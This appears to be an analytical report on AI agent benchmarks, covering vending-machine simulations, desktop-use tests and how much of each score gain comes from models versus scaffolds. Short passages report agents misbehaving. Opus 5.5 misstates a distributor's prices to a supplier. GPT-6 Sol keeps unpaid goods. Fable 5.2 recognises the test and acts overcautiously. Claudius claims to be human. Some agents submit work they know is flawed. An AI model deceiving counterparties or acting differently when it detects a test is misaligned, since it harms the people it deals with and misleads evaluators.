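The agents' activity is better evidence of coherence than their earnings. In the first version of the benchmark, all the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the top models now use them at a steady rate all year. Earnings still vary between runs. The leaderboard lists margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between them is too small to rank one above the other.

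Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, about half as much as Opus 5, although it scores higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Its successor, Fable 5.2, ranked twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper, such as the formula for sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent can therefore behave consistently for a year and still earn little because it is too cautious.

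### Why dollars are not like percentages

Nobody knows the most an agent could earn in the simulation, so the score has no known maximum comparable to a 100% success rate. Log-odds cannot be calculated either, because the simulation does not measure the share of tasks completed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, and GPT-6 Astra earned roughly a quarter of that. The $63,000 is an estimate rather than a measured human result, and an agent could in principle exceed it.

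Progress looks steady in dollars but seems to slow in percentage terms. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models, and the line rises by $822 a month. That is about 15% of Gemini 3 Pro's balance but only 5% of GPT-6 Astra's.

An agent's balance depends on its bargaining as well as its coherence, and some agents bargain dishonestly. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Dishonesty was not necessary for a high score, however, since GPT-6 Astra scored high and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

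### Twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with an ordinary computer program in a newer simulation. It gives five recent models a network of 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse to run for 180 simulated days. Demand follows sales records from real machines, orders take about three days to arrive, and each restocking visit costs 35 yuan. The ordinary program sets stock targets from the past 30 days' sales and restocks each site weekly.

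| Agent | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Spread between runs, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

The spread is the standard deviation over three runs. All 15 language-model runs ended with more than the starting 40,000 yuan, so none collapsed as runs did in 2025. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program.

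The agents also did not get better with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Changes in season and stock may explain part of this, but some agents clearly failed to learn from their records. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, even though one of the products had not sold during that period and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it. This kind of incoherence is milder than writing to the FBI because the business survives, but the agent's orders no longer match the stock information available to it.

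The five models are all from about the same time, so AutoVend does not yet show a trend.

### Claudius and other real shopkeepers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods in a project they made public in June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, by the software developer Simon Willison, lists its tools, which included web search, a place for notes and the company's Slack for talking to customers. People did the physical work.

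As a shopkeeper, Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and for a while it insisted that it was a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded at the time that it "would not hire Claudius". Both were failures of coherence, because selling the cubes at a loss contradicted its goal of making a profit and claiming to be human contradicted a basic fact about itself. Customers who enjoyed misleading Claudius made these failures more likely.

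Anthropic's December 2025 post on the second phase of *Project Vend* reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 took over the business, with access to software for keeping track of customers, and it expanded to New York and London. The Decoder adds that people could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors. Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations over the same period and kept adjusting the set-up, so the recovery can't be credited to better models alone.

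It is also easier to sell things in a friendly office than to the public. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devise their own online businesses and try to sell to the public. In early December 2026, the page listed 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes the same day. Five had made a total of 12 sales, the other ten had made none, and all 15 were losing money, with losses of $18 to $503 each. The benchmark is new, so these may be start-up costs. The losses are also better evidence of how well the models find customers than of how well they stay coherent.

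### Summaries, notes and searchable history

Developers have three main ways to keep an agent working after its context window fills up. The most common is compaction, in which the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can drop details, such as why an earlier fix failed, and a model that summarises its own summaries loses more each time. An agent can also keep written notes, which avoid this repeated compression because they stay as the agent wrote them. The third method, a searchable history, keeps the old text itself, so an agent can look up a test result it didn't write down. OpenAI added notes and searchable history to its Codex scaffold with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at first as an experimental option, but published no comparison with and without them.

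The clearest sign that such methods matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default scaffold and 99.9% in one that used compaction and preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The second setup also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. But both changes were made at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 37-point gain. The gain also may not carry over to tasks such as running a shop for a year, which differ from solving puzzles.

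Models have also gotten better at using long inputs directly. On OpenAI's test of retrieving details from 512,000 to a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. The 2025 finding that a larger memory made an agent worse may therefore no longer hold, but the newer vending results do not include that experiment.

Agents do not always use the information they store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day and never read one back. Agents in AutoVend have a notebook that survives compaction. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines, although the warehouse had only three units left. It corrected the order but made the same four impossible requests on day 168.

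## Why did agents' scores trail those on single-turn questions?

In early 2025, the best AI systems could answer about half of the science and mathematics questions that take a person an hour or more, but they completed about half of the desktop computer tasks that take a person only two minutes. The most likely reason is that developers had trained agents little on operating software, so agents made far more errors per action on a screen than in text, and these errors compounded over many actions. Weak tools and faulty tests probably explain smaller parts of the gap.

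### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, in fields from mathematics contests to driving. For each, it needed to know how long the tasks take people and how well AI systems score. Where it had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted its logistic curve to them. For OSWorld, it had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, then searched for the horizon that would produce the reported score. It also divided the human times by 0.7236, the human success rate, because a task that people often fail is harder than its length suggests.

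Time horizons for science questions, mathematics and software ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. This is consistent with its other figures, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every four months.

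Ho (2025) pointed out in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the best agent completed only 42.5% of OSWorld tasks, which take people a median of 112 seconds, while the best model on METR's software tasks completed about half of those that take people an hour. Ho expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of 2025, but they took about half a year longer.

METR called the result for any one benchmark fairly noisy. Its method can produce large errors when an agent's horizon is far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks. Leaderboards also mix different scaffolds and leave out some leading models. METR had no task-by-task results for OSWorld, so it couldn't check how strongly task length predicts difficulty there. Modest errors couldn't account for a gap of 40 to 100 times, but the two-year delay is less certain.

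Models that did well on single-turn questions did not always do well as agents. Xie and colleagues noted that Claude 3 Opus was competitive with GPT-4V on common benchmarks. On OSWorld, when given screenshots and the accessibility tree, Claude 3 Opus completed 4.41% of tasks and GPT-4V completed 12.17%.

### How small errors compound

A single-turn question needs one good response, while a task on a computer may need dozens of correct actions. Suppose that each action succeeds with the same probability *q*, independently of the others, and that the agent can never undo an error. It then completes a task of *n* actions with probability

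success = *q*^*n*.

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, where agents take about 30 actions per task. That implies a success rate per action, *q*, of about 0.994. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on the longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0. Over that many actions, a *q* of 0.994 gives a success rate of about 15%, not far from the best observed score of 20.6%.

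The match is partly luck, because the 318 calls and the 20.6% come from different models and settings. The table uses Opus 4.8's own counts.

| Opus 4.8's setting on OSWorld 2.0 | Unit counted as an action | Actions per task | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | Call | 190.5 | 32% | 18.5% |
| Several calls per step | Call | 481.8 | 6% | 20.6% |
| Several calls per step | Step | 103 | 54% | 20.6% |

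Faulty tests make the prediction even less certain. If they made a tenth of the OSWorld tasks impossible to pass, Opus 4.8 completed about 93% of the others, and the predicted success rate over 318 actions rises from 15% to 45%. This calculation shows how a tiny error rate can cause a large drop, but it isn't precise enough to predict the size of that drop.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists a binary score of 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. If every action has the same chance of error and one error fails the task, raising the score from 20.6% to 44.3% over 318 actions requires cutting the error rate per action from about 0.50% to 0.26%. The rate has to fall by almost half however many actions the task takes. If the lower of Opus 5's two listed scores, 31.4%, is more accurate, the rate has to fall by only about 27%.

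The same arithmetic can make progress on short tests look slower than it is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*, which is ln(*s*) / ln(*q*). Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single-turn questions, but it doubles the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

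Compounding errors cannot explain the whole lag. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks with at most 15 actions each, which implies an error in at least 13% of actions, more than 20 times the rate for Opus 4.8. Software agents also take many actions, but their horizons were some 50 times longer than those for computer use, so individual actions on a screen must have been much less reliable.

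### Is there a constant risk of failure?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model based on human time. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

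The constant-risk model predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR had measured these at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of those around 12 hours, compared with the less than 1% that a constant risk would imply. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, but noted that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

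Ord's model fails badly when applied to desktop tasks. The median OSWorld 2.0 workflow takes a person 48 times as long as the median OSWorld task. Under the model, an agent that completes 83.5% of the short tasks should therefore complete about 0.02% of the long ones, but Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%. The number of actions rose only about tenfold, partly because agents can use a script to do what takes a person many clicks, so the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

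In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind about the constant risk. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ*t*)^*k*).

Here λ sets the overall level of risk, and the risk stays constant during a task if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the predicted success rate on the long desktop workflows rises from 0.02% to about 16%. That is close to the observed score, but this value of *k* comes from software tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

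A falling risk of failure could mean that agents settle into a task or repair their early mistakes, but it could also appear because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes. An agent then completes about 25% of the 100-minute tasks and 12.5% of the 200-minute ones. A single constant risk would predict 6.25% for the longer tasks. The risk seems to fall because nearly all the successes at these lengths are on the easier kind of task.

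*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve like METR's cannot separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs to look for a difference between them. If the risk of failure is constant within every task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on the same task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. If the risk falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the risk rises, it is less than twice as long.

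In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The results pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in the older data release. Nine of the ten strongest models in the newer release showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising risk doesn't necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work, because difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs.

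### Do agents recover from mistakes?

Recovering from errors matters because undoing half of them raises an agent's success rate as much as making half as many. The first agents tested on OSWorld were bad at it. Xie and colleagues describe one that was looking for women's jerseys in Nike's online shop, clicked the favourites button by mistake and could not find its way back.

Later results are mixed. In Lim and colleagues' phone tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well after another agent's error as from a clean start, while a specialised model did much worse. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found that how far a model gets through a chain of dependent tasks is only partially correlated with how often it recovers from errors. GPT-5 did best on both measures, but some smaller models also recovered well, so recovery seems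 to be partly a separate skill.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents spent little of their activity on recovery and repair in long desktop workflows. That may not be a problem, since an agent that errs on 0.5% of its actions makes only about 1.6 errors in 318 actions. But the paper also reports that agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work without fixing it.

### Adding numbers for 2,000 steps

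Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long plan when someone else supplies it. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task required neither planning nor outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first addition right. But by turn 15, even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The error rate also rose during a run, whereas *q*^*n* is based on a constant rate.

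To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when the history was correct, so its length was not the problem for them, but they did worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text also tends to continue a pattern of mistakes.

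Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Among the reasoning models tested, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120.

GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01% per addition, roughly 60 times lower than the rate implied by Opus 4.8's OSWorld score. By the autumn of 2025, the best model could follow a simple plan for a very long time, so its failures on a desktop probably had other causes. The comparison is loose, because a model can add numbers in any order and never has to find a button or deal with an unexpected window. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

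### Was it a problem of vision?

Inaccurate clicks were the most visible failure of early desktop agents. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failed examples to them, according to METR. It also notes that developers had trained most models on images of much lower resolution than a modern screen.

Agents scored far below people even when they could read the screen as text, which suggests that poor vision was not the main cause. On OSWorld, GPT-4 completed 12.24% of tasks using only the accessibility tree, roughly double the 5% to 6% that the best models completed using only screenshots. People completed 72.36%. In log-odds, going from GPT-4V's screenshot score to GPT-4's text score closed about a quarter of the gap to people.

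WebArena's agents could read pages as text and never had to locate an element on the screen. People also found WebArena easier than OSWorld. When Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own testers, the testers succeeded on 88% and took a median of 35 seconds, compared with 112 seconds on OSWorld. Yet GPT-4 completed only 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, about two points more than on OSWorld.

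Poor grounding was an important cause of failures on desktops, but it was not the main reason that agents trailed in general. On OSWorld, GPT-4V did no better with both screenshots and text than GPT-4 did with text alone, even though a page's text can be very long and lose the layout. Some failures on WebArena also had nothing to do with vision. For example, GPT-4 declared more than half of the achievable tasks impossible.

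### Few recordings of people at work

Language models learn from published text, and people seldom publish records of their clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* explains that complete professional workflows are rarely public because they involve sensitive data, a company's own software or the conventions of one field. Public material tends to be introductory tutorials or advice on a single problem. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had already called for an easier way to collect recordings of computer use and train agents on them.

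The early agents' uneven results fit this explanation. People completed 70% to 75% of OSWorld tasks in every software category. GPT-4, reading the screen as text, completed 20.83% of the operating-system tasks but only 3.58% of the office tasks. Agents could type a command to force-quit a frozen program or log a computer's activity for 30 seconds, but they could not remove the highlighting from a document. Written instructions often give such commands in full but rarely describe each mouse movement.

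The agents also failed more often when the screen changed in ways that a regular computer user would hardly notice. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded about half the time, then moved the windows, made them smaller or opened irrelevant programs on top. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 50.79% to about 15%.

Developers started training general models for this work relatively late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's computer-use version came out in October 2024 and OpenAI's Operator in January 2025, well after chatbots had become good at answering questions. In May 2025, the top entry on OSWorld was UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised for graphical interfaces, so targeted training could still outweigh broader ability. Late training would also explain why METR found computer use far behind but improving at a similar rate. Agentic reinforcement learning later reduced the need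 for recordings by letting agents learn from their own attempts.

This evidence is indirect. Weak performance on office software could also come from poor vision or a long, confusing accessibility tree. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same model on different amounts of computer-use data.

### Tools and tests

METR suggested that poor tools may partly explain agents' short horizons. Better tools can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Claude Opus 4.7's score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 13.9% to 18.2% when it could send several actions at once, and GPT-5.3-Codex gained 9.3 points on OSWorld-Verified when it could receive full-resolution screenshots. But agents trailed people on OSWorld by about 60 points in 2024, so gains of this size would have closed little of the gap.

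Faulty tests don't explain most of the early gap either, because people took the same tests and scored between 72% and 78%. Faults mattered more as agents improved, because an agent that can do most tasks loses more points to a faulty grading program than one that fails nearly all of them. For instance, WebArena's official rules hid most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over a weaker model.

### Which causes had weakened by 2026?

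Finding the right place to click had become much less of a problem. GPT-6 Astra found the correct element 92.7% of the time on a test of professional software, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that basic screen control was not the main cause of agents' failures on long workflows. Self-conditioning probably mattered less too, since leading agents now reason before they act. Tools had improved, and the makers of OSWorld and WebArena had repaired many faulty tasks.

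Long sequences of steps had also become less of an obstacle, at least on moderately long tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order, while most OSWorld tasks have one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. If it had been as likely to fail each subgoal as a whole OSWorld task, it would have scored about 19% on OSWorld-Pro. The subgoals may be easier than OSWorld tasks, and the comparison means less if the score includes partial credit. But many of the remaining OSWorld failures probably come from ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, which do not become more likely with each added step.

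Agents remained weakest at keeping track of information missing from the instructions. They had to recover it from old files or messages, reconcile conflicting versions and notice when it changed. They also often failed to check their work. Either failure can ruin a long workflow even when every click is accurate.

The gap between desktop and software tasks had barely closed when measured in time horizons. If every task had the median length and METR's assumption about difficulty held, the 42.5% score on OSWorld in May 2025 would correspond to a horizon of just under 2 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8's scores in June 2026 would correspond to about 17 minutes on OSWorld-Verified and 20 on OSWorld 2.0. The desktop horizon would have grown about tenfold in 13 months, doubling roughly every four months.

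METR estimated a time horizon of 9 to 12 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, depending on the fitted curve, which is roughly 30 to 40 times longer than the desktop horizons. The desktop horizons are rough because task length predicts an agent's success less well on desktop tasks. Agents did badly on 76% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a person more than two hours, but also on 44% of those that take less than 30 minutes.

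## How much of the gain came from models, and how much from scaffolds?

On WebArena in 2023 and 2024, better scaffolds accounted for about nine tenths of the rise from 14% to 43%. Since 2025, new models have accounted for most of the gain, roughly 60% to 90% depending on the benchmark. These shares are approximate, partly because developers now train models to work with particular scaffolds.

### Splitting one gain in two

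Researchers separate the effects of models and scaffolds by running at least two models in at least two scaffolds on the same tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists four such scores, for two Claude models each run in the plain Terminus 2 scaffold and in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 81.75% |
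| Average | 73.25% | 76.4% | 74.8% |

Changing the model adds 13.85 points on average, and changing the scaffold adds 3.15. Together they make up the 17-point gap between the weakest and strongest combinations, so the model accounts for 81% of the gap and the scaffold for 19%.

Claude Code added 3.6 points to Opus 4.7's score and 2.7 points to Fable 5's. The 0.9-point difference, called the interaction, measures how much the scaffold's benefit depends on the model. It could easily be chance, because each score has a margin of error of 2 to 2.7 points. When an interaction is large, the split of the gain between model and scaffold depends on which is changed first, and averaging the two orders is only a convention.

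*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives the general definitions, which amount to

score = μ + α + β + γ + run-to-run variation.

- μ is the average over all models, scaffolds and runs.
- α is the model effect: the model's own average minus μ. For Fable 5 it is +6.9.
- β is the scaffold effect, calculated in the same way. For Claude Code it is +1.6.
- γ is the interaction: what remains of a combination's average after subtracting the other three terms.

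Many papers report shares of variance, which come from the squares of these effects. Squaring inflates the larger effect's share. In the example, the model accounts for 81% of the gain but 95% of the variance.

The result also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But they picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and their simplest scaffold did not retry after a tool failed.

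*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models of more varied strength in four scaffolds, across many benchmarks. The model effects span 45 points and the scaffold effects about 9. The two results are compatible because a company choosing among the best current models may gain more from a better scaffold, but progress over several years involves models that differ far more than the three Zhang and colleagues tested.

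### Better scaffolds around GPT-4

WebArena gives the clearest record of scaffolds improving while the model stayed nearly the same. GPT-4 scored 14.4% in July 2023. In 2024, researchers at ServiceNow ran a GPT-4 agent in BrowserGym, a framework that describes pages in more ways and lets the agent act by writing Python code as well as by clicking. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, 2024) reports that this agent scored 25.4%, slightly above the 23.5% on the public leaderboard. A newer version of GPT-4 would explain little of this rise, because in WebArena's original scaffold GPT-4o scored 13.1% in May 2024, compared with 11.7% for the first GPT-4 under the same prompt.

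*SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among policies, each a set of instructions for one kind of subtask. A policy can act on the page or call another policy. The scaffold keeps unfinished policies in a stack, and when one ends, the policy that called it continues. This raised the score of GPT-4 agents on WebArena from 14.9% to 33.5%. Part of that gain came from people's knowledge of the test, because the policies contained information about WebArena's websites.

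Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, did without such site-specific instructions and changed only what the model could see and do:

1. They removed actions that the model misused, such as hovering, pressing key combinations and switching tabs.
2. They showed the whole page at once, because agents tended to scroll up and down without a purpose.
3. They cut repetitive text from the page description.
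4. They added actions for writing a note, dividing the plan into subgoals and abandoning a subgoal that wasn't working.

AgentOccam scored 26.6 points more than a similar agent without these changes. The percentages that Yang and colleagues give imply that the two agents scored about 43.1% and 16.5%. The scaffold therefore accounts for about 93% of the 28.7-point gap between GPT-4's first score and AgentOccam's.

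Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly tripled GPT-4V's screenshot-only score on OSWorld in 2024. Scaffolds drove some other gains in this period, but this one probably came mostly from the model, which Anthropic had trained to use a computer.

### New models in an unchanged scaffold

Vals AI ran 67 models in Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows five of OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
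|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 14.6% | 1,420,000 | $1.08 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 37.1% | 370,000 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 51.7% | 128,000 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 58.4% | 169,000 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 73.2% | 242,000 | $0.76 |

The score rose by 58.6 points in a year without any improvement to the scaffold. The gain didn't come from higher spending either, since GPT-5.5 used about a sixth as many tokens as GPT-4.1 and cost less.

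GPT-5.5's top score for this version on the official leaderboard was 82.0%, so a better scaffold added about another nine points. The model therefore accounts for 87% of the total rise, or 84% in log-odds. The split might be different if the scaffold were changed first, but calculating it would require a score for GPT-4.1 in the newer scaffold.

Newer models also accounted for most of the later gains on WebArena's own websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) has 532 tedious tasks on these sites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. With the BrowserGym scaffold, GPT-4o completed 3.4% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 48.3%. With AgentOccam, they completed 6.8% and 45.1%. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 added 41.6 points on average, while switching scaffolds made almost no difference on average. AgentOccam doubled GPT-4o's score relative to BrowserGym but did not help GPT-5. A poorly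 suited scaffold could still lower scores. The general-purpose scaffold OpenHands reached only 33.1%, apparently also with GPT-5.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* made this kind of comparison on nine benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built a single system for testing different models with different scaffolds. They ran nine models for a total of 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same scaffold.

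With the old SeeAct scaffold, scores on Online-Mind2Web rose from 30.3% for GPT-4.1 to 42.3% for GPT-5, and from 28.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 36.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, according to the leaderboard's *SeeAct* page. But the effect of the scaffold depended heavily on the model, as Claude models did better with Browser Use and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Scaffolds written for one benchmark usually beat a general one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing scientific results, and 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. One specialised scaffold for τ-bench contained some of the benchmark's test tasks as examples, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results.

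*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) later analysed a larger set of this leaderboard's results, covering 54 models. It estimated how well each benchmark's ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) scored between 0.94 and 0.99 when only the tasks changed. Rankings of the models alone, which also had to hold up in other scaffolds, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

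Online-Mind2Web had the lowest value, 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. They are still good reason to distrust a lead of a few points in one scaffold, but not a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### What a better scaffold adds in 2026

Several models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 have scores in both Terminus 2 and their developer's own scaffold.

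| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | −8.1 |

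The average difference is only 1.4 points. Scaffolds from other companies can add more. Willison analysed the results on version 2.0 in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65.5% in Terminus 2 and 77.3% in a scaffold called Droid. Out of 445 attempts in each scaffold, the model gave 70 wrong results in Terminus 2 and 73 in Droid. But another 87 attempts in Terminus 2 ended in an error, nearly always a timeout, compared with 28 in Droid. Droid therefore mainly helped the model finish in time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best scaffold beat Terminus 2 by a similar margin, mostly because the model gave fewer wrong results.

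A developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold across three sets of tasks, and the GPT model never got its highest score in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The ranking of models also depended on the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but trailed it by as much as 30 points in the Pi scaffold.

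Newer versions of a scaffold may add little. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. It also cites results from Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

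A single setting can distort a comparison between models. Full-resolution screenshots raised GPT-5.3-Codex's OSWorld-Verified score from 64.7% to 74.0%. Its successor, GPT-5.4, scored 75.0%, which is 10.3 points above the first score but only one point above the second. If GPT-5.4 also used full-resolution screenshots, as seems likely, the screenshot setting accounts for 9.3 of the 10.3 points.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

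ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on simple two-dimensional games. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so it is not a plain success rate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's settings |
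|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold retained the model's private reasoning and summarised old history. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the standard scaffold deleted this reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

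OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's as 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Switching models on that scaffold therefore accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points between the listed scores, or 60%. Calculating the model's share with the settings changed first would require Sol's score on the same private games with OpenAI's settings. If those settings nearly tripled Sol's score there too, to about 22%, the model's share would be 84%.

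Companies other than OpenAI can produce gains this large. TNW reports that, with a scaffold built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard scaffold compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other setup shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The second setup is closer to how customers use the model.

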